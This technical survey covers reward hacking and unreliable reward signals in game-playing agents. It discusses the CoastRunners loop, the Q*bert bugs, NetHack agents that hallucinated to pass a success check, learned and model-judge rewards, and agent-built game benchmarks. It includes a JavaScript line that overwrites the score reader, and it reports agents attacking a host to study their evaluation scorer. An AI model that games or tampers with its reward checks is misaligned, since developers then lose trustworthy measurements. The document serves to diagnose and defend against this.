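As the last column shows, an agent playing Snake or Gradius stops earning points only when it fails, so it has to survive to score more, as a good player would. In CoastRunners and the StarCraft battles, the agent stops earning points when it achieves the goal. A developer can check before training whether achieving the goal would make the agent lose future points. If so, the reward for achieving it has to make up for the lost points.

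NetHack passes that test, because an agent stops scoring when it dies and no agent survives nearly long enough to win. But an agent can earn points without getting closer to the amulet. Killing weak monsters at first gives a character some experience, which helps it survive deeper in the dungeon, but after a while the same kills only add to the score. Bonuses for gold can have the same problem. A developer who can read the game state could stop rewarding kills on a level once the character has outgrown it, but would have to decide when that is.

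Human scores are a poor way to find these faults. People who play CoastRunners well probably hit more targets and also finish sooner, so score and success may rise together in every recorded game. A high score stops indicating success only when an agent does something that people don't. A better check is to watch the trained agent's own highest-scoring episodes, since a single recording of the boat in the lagoon would have exposed the problem.

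Developers have to keep comparing score with success for as long as training continues, because the two can diverge after an early match. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together early in training, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An agent that is still learning to steer a boat will both hit more targets and get farther round the course, so a developer who made the comparison only at that stage would conclude that the score is sound.

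## Bugs in the game and errors in the reader

In CoastRunners, the game counted points as its programmers intended, and OpenAI's software read them correctly. An agent can also collect reward because of bugs. A bug in the game can raise the score when it shouldn't rise, and one in the score reader or success check can give the agent points or successes that the game never awarded.

Let $v_t$ be the points that a game's rules should award at step *t*, $g_t$ the points it actually awards, and $r_t$ the reward that the reader produces. The total error is

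$$r_t - v_t = (g_t - v_t) + (r_t - g_t)$$

where $g_t - v_t$ comes from a bug in the game and $r_t - g_t$ from an error in the reader, such as a misread digit. The usual test of a reader, comparing its total with the score on the screen, measures only $r_t - g_t$. An agent that exploits a bug in the game passes this test, because the false points are on the screen too.

### A million points in Q*bert

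In Q*bert, the player hops on a pyramid of cubes to change the colour of each one, and a new round begins when all have changed. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that needs only the final score of each episode. At every iteration, their program made 798 copies of a neural network, changed each copy's weights slightly at random, and let each one play. It ranked the copies by score and moved the network's weights towards those of the best 50.

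One of the resulting agents completed the first round and kept hopping from cube to cube, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the second round didn't start, the cubes blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the episode's time limit.

The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. In 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how long the agent had to wait at the start, the same network got a low score. Its average was 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. That average is not typical of games with or without the bug. The median would have been low and would have better shown how well the agent usually played.

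The evolution strategy also found a loop in Q*bert that required no bug. The agent waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. Killing the enemy earned enough points to regain the lost life. This is reward farming, like circling in the lagoon, and the same remedies apply. The blinking cubes need a different remedy because the game had malfunctioned.

An evolution strategy that uses only ranks treats a score of a million like any other top score. An outlier this large can distort training more when the method uses the size of the score. Suppose a training program runs eight episodes of a game and normalises their scores within the group, as Qiu and colleagues did with returns from their browser games. Six episodes score 10,000, one scores 12,000 and one scores 8,000. The table shows what happens if the agent finds a bug worth a million points in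 one of the episodes that scored 10,000.

| Score | Advantage if no episode finds the bug | Advantage if one episode finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | – | +2.65 |
| 12,000 | +2.00 | −0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| 8,000 | −2.00 | −0.38 |

Training now strongly favours the bug and hardly distinguishes between good and bad play in the other seven episodes. Clipping each reward to 1 wouldn't necessarily help, because a bug that adds points many times per second still earns more than ordinary play.

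### Walls in Sonic, and when a bug is fair play

The Sonic agent that OpenAI trained with PPO also exploited a bug in the game itself, which let Sonic slip through solid walls. The reader correctly recorded that he had moved farther to the right.

People also exploit bugs on purpose. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, look for walls that a character can pass through and practise the exact movements required. Their communities often rank runs with and without such glitches separately, and either kind can take great skill.

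Slipping through a wall brought the Sonic agent closer to the end of its level, much as a speedrunner's glitch usually leads to the end of the game, so it served the goal as well as the reward. The Q*bert bug, which made the cubes blink, raised the score but kept the agent from ever reaching the second round. A developer who wants an agent to finish Sonic levels quickly could reasonably accept the wall trick, but there are few reasons to accept the Q*bert exploit, except perhaps to search for bugs.

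Even a glitch that serves the goal can spoil training if the agent is supposed to learn something that carries over to other games, since few of them will have the same gap in the same kind of wall. Within the Sonic series, though, the trick might carry over quite well. OpenAI chose Sega Genesis games partly because their levels tend to share the same physics. An agent could then do well on unseen levels because it learned a bug rather than how to find a route, and the score alone wouldn't show which.

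Dharna and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which researchers trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the shooter Doom. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming or put them out as they formed. Monsters in the actual game don't behave like this, so the trick was useless outside the imitation.

### Changing the game or its wrapper

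The best remedy for a bug in the game is to fix it, which requires the source code or at least control over the rules. NetHack's developers fixed an exploit used by BotHack, which made its character strong by creating and killing large numbers of black puddings, a type of monster.

Fixing one bug may only lead agents to exploit another. In a hide-and-seek game that Dharna and colleagues discuss, the hiding team learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever, because the playing area had no boundary. The researchers added a boundary and a penalty for leaving the area. Agents later learned to push a ramp through the boundary by hitting a corner at the right angle, so the other team couldn't use it. They also learned to stand on a box and ride it, because the simulator let them apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

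Sometimes the fault lies in the wrapper, the code that connects a game to the agent. In early experiments with small StarCraft II battles, according to Dharna and colleagues, agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well, so rewards rose and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. The game had no bug, and the reader detected the rewards correctly, but the agents hadn't earned them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer intervene.

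A developer who wraps an old console game usually can't fix its bugs, but the host can detect when something has gone wrong and end the episode. In Q*bert, for example, it could read the round number and the colours of the cubes from memory, and stop if every cube has changed but the next round hasn't started after a few seconds. The agent would keep the points it had earned but couldn't collect a million more. Each bug takes some work to handle this way, and someone has to discover it first.

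Fixing a bug changes the game that agents play, so results from before and after the fix cannot be compared. An error in the reader is easier to correct. If the host has saved the game states or the button presses, the developer can use the corrected reader to rescore the old episodes without having the agents play again. But neither repair corrects a policy that has already learned from false rewards, so the developer has to return to a version from before the error or start training again.

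### How a hallucination passed for the Oracle

The NetHack agent that hallucinated instead of finding the Oracle comes from *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports a success rate of about 30 per cent, lower than the 40 per cent in Dharna and colleagues' retelling.

Klissarov and colleagues wanted to give agents some common sense about what counts as progress. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of messages that NetHack displays during play and asked which one it preferred. They then trained a smaller network to turn these preferences into a number, which they added to the task's own reward:

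$$r = \alpha_1 r_{\text{message}} + \alpha_2 r_{\text{task}}$$

The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weight of each part. The agent received $r_{\text{message}}$ for messages such as "The door opens", with less for each repetition in an episode, and an $r_{\text{task}}$ of 50 for finding the Oracle.

To determine success, the environment tested whether a character near the agent appeared to be the Oracle. NetHack has a number, called a glyph, for each kind of monster or object it can draw. The condition therefore amounted to

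$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the game draws the Oracle's glyph next to the agent} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In ordinary play, the game draws the Oracle's glyph only where the Oracle is, so checking for the glyph works as well as checking for the Oracle itself. When the player's character hallucinates, the game still records what each monster really is but draws it as something else, chosen at random. If a monster next to the agent happens to look like the Oracle, $C$ is 1. The check didn't test what kind of monster it really was, how deep in the dungeon the agent was, or whether the agent was hallucinating, even though the bottom line of the screen showed the word "Hallu".

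Exploiting this took considerable skill. The agent had to survive for thousands of turns before it found a yellow mould to kill and eat. It then had to find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if the monster attacked first, because a dead monster could not turn into the Oracle.

Hallucination is an intended part of NetHack, so removing it from the game would have been the wrong fix. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a version of the task in which success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Agents trained with their method still did well, though they succeeded less often. Checking the monster's true identity in the game state would also work, and would cover any other effect that alters the display. Requiring a minimum depth would have blocked the trick on the first level, but an agent could still have hallucinated the Oracle farther down.

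The faulty check could easily have gone unnoticed. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never exploited it, probably because they didn't survive long enough. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", because the reward from the messages produced sensible play on its own and led to the trick only when combined with the task's reward. When they reworded their instructions to Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle as intended. A success check that works for weak agents, or in a single training run with a strong one, may still contain such an error.

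### Items that no one crafted in Minecraft

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar error in OpenAI's work on Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. OpenAI first trained a model to imitate recorded human play, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to obtain a series of increasingly advanced items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The player can't use this phantom item, and Minecraft doesn't record it as crafted, but the reward function counted it because it was based on the contents of the inventory.

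This case involves both a flaw in the game's display and an error in the reader. The developer can leave the display unchanged and correct the reward by basing it on the crafting event that the game records. The game's inventory and its record of crafted items may not always agree.

The false reward also prevented further learning. The agent received a reward for a crafting table it didn't have, and without a table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe or anything more advanced. A second agent, which had practised imitating the first few minutes of human games, avoided this problem. It already tended to make real tables, and the rewards for later items made a real table more valuable than a false one. A reader error may therefore do the most harm early in training, before an agent has experienced what the real achievement leads to.

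### When one false reading decides a benchmark result

Because GameWorld keeps the best progress in each run, a single wrong reading can determine the result. For example, a game's variables might still hold values from the previous level while the next one loads. If those values meet the target, the success check would count the task as complete before the agent had done anything. The evaluator can prevent this by taking its first reading only after play begins, or by requiring the success condition to hold for several readings in a row.

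Reporting the best of several attempts makes such errors more likely to affect the reported result. Qiu and colleagues report the best of up to eight attempts when a model writes a program to play a GameWorld task, and the best of up to 32 when four copies of the model work as a team. If each attempt at a task independently had a 5 per cent chance of a false success, at least one false success would occur in 34 per cent of sets of eight attempts ($1 - 0.95^8$) and in 81 per cent of sets of 32.

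Each false success can add at most 0.59 percentage points to the average over GameWorld's 170 tasks, so two would add at most 1.18. The teams averaged 59.82 per cent progress, against 47.80 per cent for a model working alone and 30.90 per cent for the small model that played directly. Two errors would barely affect these comparisons, but they would matter more in a ranking of models only a point apart.

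Qiu and colleagues gave every method zero on all five tasks of one game, Captain Callisto. This treats all methods alike but lowers their averages. Over the other 165 tasks, the teams' average would be 61.63 per cent and the small model's 31.84. Leaving out a game that a benchmark can't score properly would be just as fair, but anyone comparing results has to know which rule applies, because the choice changes these averages by up to 1.8 points.

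### Keeping the reader out of the agent's reach

The agents in Q*bert, NetHack and Minecraft could only play the game. Some newer agents can also run commands, edit files and open web pages, so they may not need a flaw in the game or the reader to get reward they didn't earn.

In the Snake program shown earlier, the host obtains the score by calling `window.__RL_GET_SCORE__`, which returns the variable `p`. An agent that can open the browser's console, a window for typing commands to the page, could enter this line:

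```javascript
window.__RL_GET_SCORE__ = () => 1000000;
```

From then on, the host would read a score of one million, whatever happened in the game. The developer could make the reader impossible to overwrite, but the agent could type `p = 1000000` instead. The reader would then return the variable's true value, and the screen would show the same number. Hiding `p` inside a function makes this harder, though an agent that can edit the page's code could still change it.

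| What the agent can use | How it could interfere | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Browser console | Replace the reader or change the score | Accept only key presses and mouse actions inside the game, and block keys that open the console |
| Files | Edit a saved game, the scoring code or the recorded result | Keep them on a computer to which the agent has no access |
| Network | Contact the scoring program or send it false results | Block all connections between the agent and that program |

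In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, their main aim seemed to be to understand how the scorer of their evaluation worked.

An agent can have useful tools without access to the scorer. In Qiu and colleagues' study, a model writing game-playing programs can edit files, inspect images and run Python. But it can play only by submitting a finished program, which it can't change during the attempt. That program receives screenshots and returns key presses and mouse actions. Afterwards, the model gets the screenshots, a record of the inputs and their timing, and any error messages. It doesn't see how much progress the evaluator recorded or whether the attempt counted as a success. When team members review each other's work, they see the submitted programs and recordings, but not the evaluator's results.

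Withholding the results is useful even if the agent can't alter them. A model that could see its official progress after each attempt might notice that a certain loading screen counts as a success and write a program to reach it. Reinforcement learning can't avoid this risk entirely, because the reward itself conveys the results. Isolation protects the reader from tampering but doesn't correct its errors. The NetHack agent never saw the code that checked for the Oracle, but training still made whatever satisfied the check more likely.

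If a game always responds the same way to the same inputs, the host can test for tampering by replaying a run. It records the agent's key presses and their timing, replays them in a copy of the game that the agent has never touched, and compares the two scores. If the agent had set `p` to a million from the console, the replay score would include only the points for the apples the snake ate. The test would miss a bug like the one in Q*bert, because the bug would recur in the replay and the scores would match.

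## Using a model as judge when no score can be read

A score reader does not work in a game that keeps no score. Qiu and colleagues' coding agent found no score in 37 per cent of its browser games. A developer can write a success check instead, but this requires access to the game state and separate work for each game.

The two main alternatives to reading a score both use a model to judge the agent's play. A developer can train a model to predict reward from examples, such as recordings of skilled play or people's choices between pairs of clips. Or the developer can show the agent's play to a vision-language model and ask whether the agent has made progress on the task.

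### What a learned reward responds to

A learned reward can match the true one for the wrong reason. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained neural networks to predict the reward in Atari games from the last four frames. They used the games' true rewards as training data instead of human judgments, which made the task easy. To find out what the networks relied on, they blurred one part of the screen at a time and measured how much the prediction changed.

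In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the ball's position mattered most to the network. The game draws the new score one step after the reward, too late to help the network. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most. The network didn't have to recognise digits, because any change in them meant that the player had scored.

Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen without retraining the networks. The Breakout predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. They also trained policies on the true and the learned rewards, with these results in game points:

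| Game | Score on screen | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | No | 934.0 | 540.0 |

With the display removed, the noisy Seaquest reward still produced a policy that earned 58 per cent as much as one trained on the true reward, compared with 41 per cent when the display was in place. The comparison is rough because removing the display also nearly halved what the policy trained on the true reward earned, even though that reward hadn't changed. Luck may explain part of these differences. But the policy trained on the noisy reward played better than chance, so a reward can be inaccurate from step to step and still be useful for training.

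Noise in a learned reward does less harm than a consistent mistake. Michaud and colleagues trained another network on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal block. Because the agent covers the block on arrival, the network learned to output 1 whenever the picture showed no goal block. When they deleted the block from the picture, the network output nearly 1 although the agent had not reached the goal. Policies trained on this reward still did well, even in a grid with two goals. They would fail if the grid contained an object that made the goals disappear, since the agent would earn reward for touching it.

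### Following one player's video

In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) obtained a reward from a recording without using the game's score. They chose three Atari games where points are so rare that ordinary agents hardly ever find any.

The first problem was that YouTube videos differ from the emulator's picture in size, colour and added graphics. The researchers trained a network to convert each frame into a list of numbers that would be similar for the same moment in different videos. The network learned by estimating how far apart in time two frames were, and whether a sound belonged to a frame. Sounds help because games often play one when the player picks up something important, such as a key.

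Aytar and colleagues then saved every sixteenth frame of one video as a checkpoint, or about one per second. The agent earned 0.5 whenever

$$f(x)\cdot f(c) > 0.5$$

and nothing otherwise. Here $x$ is the agent's current frame, $c$ is a checkpoint, and $f$ gives a frame's list of numbers, scaled so that two identical frames have a product of 1. Only the next two checkpoints count, so the agent can't earn more by returning to old ones.

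| Game | Average human | Video reward only | Video reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

The same kind of agent earned nothing in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall! when trained on the game's score alone. But the video reward ties the agent to one player's route. If the agent skipped several checkpoints, it would stop earning reward, because the next two it could be rewarded for would be behind it.

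### Rank-Then-Act

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) also learns from recordings but doesn't require the agent to follow a set route. It trains a vision-language model to put shuffled frames in order, then rewards an agent when frames from its own play are easy to put in order.

In the first stage, the model receives 15 frames from a recording of skilled play. The first frame stays in place as a starting point and the others are in random order. The model describes each of these and gives it a rank, with higher ranks for later frames. Without the shuffling, it could get every rank right just by counting. Its training reward is the Spearman correlation between its ranks $p_i$ and the true positions $q_i$. For *n* frames without ties, this is

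$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - q_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the second stage, the ranking model no longer changes, and a policy learns to play. Every 15 steps, the host shuffles the agent's latest frames, asks the model to rank them, and compares the ranks with the order in which the frames occurred. It does this twice with different shuffles and uses the average correlation as the reward. The steps in between earn 0. Here is how the reward would work with only five ranked frames:

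| What the agent does | Ranks given to its frames, from first to last | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advances steadily | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| Advances, but the model confuses two frames | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 0.9 |
| Paces back and forth | 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 | 0 |
| Retreats | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 |

In the Game Boy puzzle game Catrap, one run that made progress towards completing the level earned 0.77, and one that paced back and forth earned −0.04.

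The training footage included human recordings of eight Catrap levels, a complete Catrap playthrough and 70 other Game Boy playthroughs from YouTube. Maksyuta and colleagues cropped the Game Boy frames to remove clues such as elapsed time and remaining lives. With a clock in the frame, a model could order the frames without learning anything about the game, much as the Seaquest network attended to the score.

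The ability to order frames carried over only partly to new material. On the eight Catrap levels, the untrained model's average correlation was about −0.05. Training on the YouTube collection raised it to 0.40, and training on all the Catrap levels raised it to 0.57. A model trained on level 1 alone scored 0.60 on level 2 but −0.12 on level 3.

Maksyuta and colleagues then trained policies on three Catrap levels and on the opening of Kirby, up to the first boss. The table gives success rates, averaged over five training runs for each of the first five rows and three runs for each of the last three.

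| Source of the reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Same method, ranking model not trained | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Same method, Gemini 3.1 as ranking model | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rank2Reward, an earlier video method | 60% | 20% | 13% | – |
| True success, rewarded at the end | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank-Then-Act, trained on other YouTube games | 100% | 47% | 60% | 20% |
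| Rank-Then-Act, trained on a simulated robot arm | 100% | 87% | 53% | 13% |
| Rank-Then-Act, trained on people assembling sofas | 100% | 7% | 20% | 0% |

In Catrap, the model's reward worked better than the true reward, probably because it came every 15 steps while the true reward came only after a success. It did not measure success more accurately. In Kirby, the true reward worked far better, and the model's reward correlated only weakly with the success rate during training (0.13, compared with 0.76 on Catrap's second level).

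The last three rows are harder to explain. A ranking model trained on footage of a robot arm was at least as useful as one trained on footage of Catrap, so it may have learned something general about what progress looks like. But results varied widely between runs, and the sofa videos helped little beyond the easiest level. The model trained on YouTube games had a correlation of only 0.31 on the second level. Every policy trained with it still completed that level, so a mediocre judge was good enough for an easy task, as in Seaquest.

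The reward formula itself has a weakness, because it rewards steady progress equally however slow it is. An agent that finishes a level in 30 steps can collect a total reward of at most 2, while one that advances slowly for the full 64 steps is judged five times and can collect up to 5. The perfect success rate on the second level suggests that agents didn't exploit this there, but a developer could remove the incentive by adding a bonus for finishing.

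### PlaySuite's video judge

A ranking model needs suitable recordings, which may not exist for thousands of little-known games. *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a general model to watch the agent play and judge its performance. The benchmark contains 5,630 games from itch.io and 104 from PyWeek, a game-writing competition. It uses the judge only to evaluate agents, not to train them.

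The judge is Qwen3.5-9B, which receives one video frame per second. It doesn't choose the final rating. It lists events it has seen and when they happened, and a fixed rule converts the list into one of five levels:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 0, None | Nothing that meets a higher level |
| 1, Minimal | At least two distinct interactions show that the player has control |
| 2, Partial | The score rises, or the player reaches a new area or level |
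| 3, Substantial | Both of these happen, or the player completes an intermediate objective |
| 4, Completed | The screen clearly shows that the game is complete |

Each event has a timestamp, so a person can check it in the video. The rule also applies the same standard to every game.

Varghese and colleagues compared the judge with six people on 60 videos. The people's ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.624, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Adding the judge as a seventh rater lowered alpha only to 0.605. The judge was within one level of a human rating in 90.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 93.0 per cent between two people. A model three times as large reached 91.6 per cent, too small a gain to justify its cost.

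The 90.4 per cent figure is limited evidence because most runs were near the bottom of the five-level scale, with the tested agents averaging between about 0.3 and 1.4. A judge that rated every video Minimal would be within one level of any human rating of None, Minimal or Partial. The alpha values are better evidence. They suggest that the judge is nearly as consistent with the human raters as another person would be, though people also disagree considerably about these videos.

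The rating is also a weak measure of skill, since a single point is enough for Partial. The boat in CoastRunners, which never finishes the race, could be rated Substantial for reaching the lagoon and raising its score. A judge with these rules would then reward the boat for the same behavior that the game's score does.

### Rewards from Gemini in SIMA 2

In *SIMA 2*, DeepMind used programmed checks for the main training but added two Gemini models, one to set tasks and one to supply rewards, so that the agent could keep learning in unfamiliar worlds. DeepMind reports that the agent taught itself new skills this way.

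Some of those worlds came from Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive scene from a text description or a picture. Such a scene has no program that keeps a score or an inventory, so a model that judges the on-screen images may be the only practical source of reward.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard for these judges. DeepMind collected ratings of recorded play partly to calibrate its reward models. In its evaluations, it got five independent ratings for each video because raters did not always agree on whether the agent had succeeded.

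### Agents that score their own moves

Letting the agent judge itself would be simpler still. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used seven text-based games to test whether it can. With each move, a language model predicted how many points the move would earn. The game computed the true reward but did not show it to the model. The comparison of predicted and true rewards covers seven models and 116,117 moves.

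In the table, agreement is the share of moves where the model and the game agreed on whether the move earned points. The other columns divide the disagreements into false points, which only the model awarded, and missed points, which only the game awarded.

| Game | Agreement | False points | Missed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
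| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Nullify (arithmetic) | 82.7% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Trust Evolution (cooperate or cheat) | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% |
| Chess (tracking pieces) | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% |

Agreement is high partly because most moves earn nothing, so a model can usually be right by predicting no reward. The errors matter more for training, and in five of the seven games they were mostly false points. At the rate for Snake, a 64-move episode would contain about seven moves with false points. The best average score any model achieved in the stricter test version of Snake was 10.7, so false points could make up a large part of the reward.

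Shi and colleagues had models score a move before seeing its result, which is harder than judging a recording. A judge that sees the next position should make fewer mistakes in Snake, because the new board shows whether the move was good. Seeing the next position would help less in Trust Evolution, where the value of a move depends on the opponent's hidden strategy.

Models that judged themselves more accurately did not improve faster. The models could reuse their earlier games, either in full or as notes, but the accuracy of the scores they gave themselves had a correlation of −0.01 with how much they improved by the next test. This result does not cover training on those scores as rewards.

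In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen3-8B on its own play, keeping moves it had rated highly and discarding or correcting the rest. The model's score in Trust Evolution rose from 0 to as much as 30, but its score in Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and never recovered. Inaccurate self-ratings may have caused the drop, but the model may also have overfit to the easier version of the game used for practice.

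### Choosing between a judge and a score reader

| | Score reader | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Rare once the reader works, but an undetected error can recur in every episode | Common in places: 3 to 37 per cent of moves when agents scored themselves |
| Cost per step | Reading a few bytes or one variable | Two model calls every 15 steps in Rank-Then-Act |
| Delay | Usually none beyond the game's own animations | Up to 15 steps in Rank-Then-Act, and until after the run in PlaySuite |
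| What an agent can exploit | Loopholes in the scoring rules, bugs in the game and errors in the reader | Anything that looks like progress to the model |

The compute used by a judge adds up quickly. Training one Rank-Then-Act policy took 57,600 game steps, which means at least 7,680 calls to the ranking model. The run took up to 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, though some of that time went to the policy, itself a model with seven billion parameters.

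Calling the judge more often doesn't necessarily help. On Catrap's second level, policies needed about 37 training updates with a reward every 15 steps and about 176 with one every 5. With a single reward at the end, the large policy's success rate fell to 33 per cent, while a small neural network's rose from 79 to 100 per cent. The best interval between rewards therefore depends on the policy as well as the game.

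The main argument for using a judge is that it can respond to the purpose of a task when the score does not. Maksyuta and colleagues tested a case similar to the boat's laps by editing recordings so that the action ran forwards and backwards. When each judgment covered three to five seconds, the total reward stayed level or fell during the repetition, then rose sharply when the recording continued to the goal. A score that adds points for every lap would have kept rising. A judge can also recognise results that the game never records.

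The same test supports the opposite case. With one-second windows, the reward kept rising even though the action made no overall progress, because each window viewed alone looked like progress. With much longer windows, the reward was close to zero, which would give an agent little to learn from. A developer therefore has to find a suitable length. Even then, a loop that takes longer than the window might still earn reward.

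Unfamiliar scenes cause other mistakes. A ranking model trained on a different Catrap level gave a score of 0.66 to a character that walked into a dead end. In Kirby, where the background moves, a poorly trained ranking model gave obvious progress only 0.15. In robot tasks, Maksyuta and colleagues found that their method sometimes gave high rewards to movements that looked plausible but failed. Results improved when they added a second reward from a network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's.

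When successes are rare, even a judge with a low false positive rate can accept more failures than successes. Suppose a judge recognises every success but also accepts 5 per cent of failures. If the agent succeeds in 1 per cent of its episodes, about 83 per cent of the episodes that the judge accepts are failures. Once the agent succeeds half the time, that share falls below 5 per cent.

On present evidence, a working score reader is better than a judge wherever the score measures good play, because it is cheaper to run and makes fewer errors. A judge is worth using where no such score exists. However, a judge's accuracy on ordinary recordings isn't enough to justify training on it. The agents in PlaySuite had never trained against the judge, so they had no chance to learn what fools it. A developer who used that judge as a reward would need to repeat the comparison with human raters during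 training, on the episodes the judge rated highest.

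## Assembling large collections of environments

Varghese and colleagues could include 5,734 games in PlaySuite because their judge needs only a gameplay video. Jiang and colleagues, who measure progress from the game state, have 568 games. Obtaining a reward from each game that a developer can trust is now a bigger obstacle than getting thousands of games to run.

### Running a game is the easier part

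Games draw pictures, respond to buttons and take the time from the computer's clock, so a program can operate them all in much the same way. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper that intercepts this clock, so an agent can play a commercial game frame by frame without changes to the game's code. *PlayTrain* describes a faster way to run JavaScript games, without a browser. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) ran more than 400 environments for ordinary software at once on 1,600 processors.

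Rewards have no common interface across games, because each game names its variables differently and changes them by its own rules. Magne and colleagues' wrapper works with any game that relies on the system clock, but it doesn't provide a reward, so people had to judge whether the agent succeeded at the 30 test tasks.

Jiang and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent 20 web games and descriptions of 145 tasks, and asked it to build the environments. It built 120 of the tasks incorrectly. It replaced three of the games with games of its own and left another unplayable. In most of the other faulty tasks, the progress measure or success check did not track what happened in the game.

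The table compares the main ways of obtaining rewards in bulk.

| Method | Work for each game | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Integration by hand (Gym Retro) | Find the memory addresses, write the reward and end conditions, test over several levels | About 1,000 console games |
| Screen reading (Universe) | Locate the score on the screen; one network reads the digits in every game | Rewards for 100 of the first 1,000 Flash games |
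| Coding agent that looks for a score | Read the source code and add one line | 395 of 2,522 browser games |
| Coding agents that write and test whole tasks | $21 to $26 in model fees | 568 web games with 3,436 tasks |

Qiu and colleagues used the third method and Jiang and colleagues the fourth. The yields aren't directly comparable, because the developers started from different pools of games and the last method produces about six tasks per game instead of one score. Testing accounts for most of that method's cost. A typical build cost $21.25, of which $2.96 was for the agent that built and repaired the environment and the rest was for the agents that played it.

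### How Game2Player builds and tests a game

Game2Player, a system by Jiang and colleagues, begins with an agent called the Scout, which searches game portals for games that one person can play offline in a browser. The Scout checks whether each game restarts reliably, whether its goals divide into short tasks, and how a program could read its state.

A coding agent, the Builder, then proposes tasks and cites the source code or its own play as evidence that they are possible. Each task has a written instruction, a routine that brings the game to the starting position, a progress measure between 0 and 1, and a success check. In one task from a mining game, progress rises with each delivery of iron, and the player succeeds by buying a particular drill.

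The system freezes this list of tasks before the Builder writes any code. The Builder may drop up to a third of the tasks if they cannot be completed in the game or measured faithfully, but it may not drop or simplify a task because it is hard. Without this rule, weakening the tasks would be the easiest way to get an environment accepted. The Builder's instructions also forbid counting movement itself as progress.

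The Builder next packages the game for offline use, exposes the variables needed for scoring, and writes the start routines and checks. It tests this work with inputs it designed and variables it chose, so its tests can share its mistakes. Two other agents therefore attempt every task. The VLM Player sees screenshots and a guide to the controls, and the game pauses while it decides. The Coding Player writes a program that plays in real time, using only information a person could see or infer from the screen.

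If a player attributes a failure to the environment, it files a report that cites the recorded episode. The fault might be a key with no effect, a progress measure that never changes, or a success check that accepts an unfinished task. The Coding Player can also request a visible quantity that its program cannot read, such as the position of the terrain. Neither player may ask for hidden information or an easier task.

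Players sometimes blame the game for their own errors, so the Builder replays the episode and compares the claim with the video and the recorded state before it repairs anything. It needs evidence to reject a report, and failing to reproduce the fault isn't enough. The players then try again. Jiang and colleagues accept an environment once the Builder has fixed or disproved every report and an automatic check finds no obvious errors or shortcuts. Among the 298 games with complete records, the Builder resumed work on 134 because of reports.

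### Why a quarter of the tasks stayed wrong

To measure what the reports add, Jiang and colleagues built the 20 games with and without them. An auditing model compared every task with the original game, and people checked its verdicts. The researchers ran the whole experiment with two different models as the Builder.

| | General-purpose agent | Game2Player without reports | Game2Player with reports |
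|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra: correct tasks | 25 (17%) | 94 (65%) | 105 (72%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra: also completed by a program | 1 | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol: correct tasks | 48 (33%) | 136 (94%) | 136 (94%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol: also completed by a program | 25 | 62 | 82 |

Most of the rise from 65 to 72 per cent came from one repair. In *There Is No Game*, the Coding Player detected that progress stopped at 0.9. The Builder had attached its code to the game's events before some of the variables existed, so the code did not record later events. Correcting this fixed all nine of the game's tasks, which made up nine of the eleven tasks fixed through the reports.

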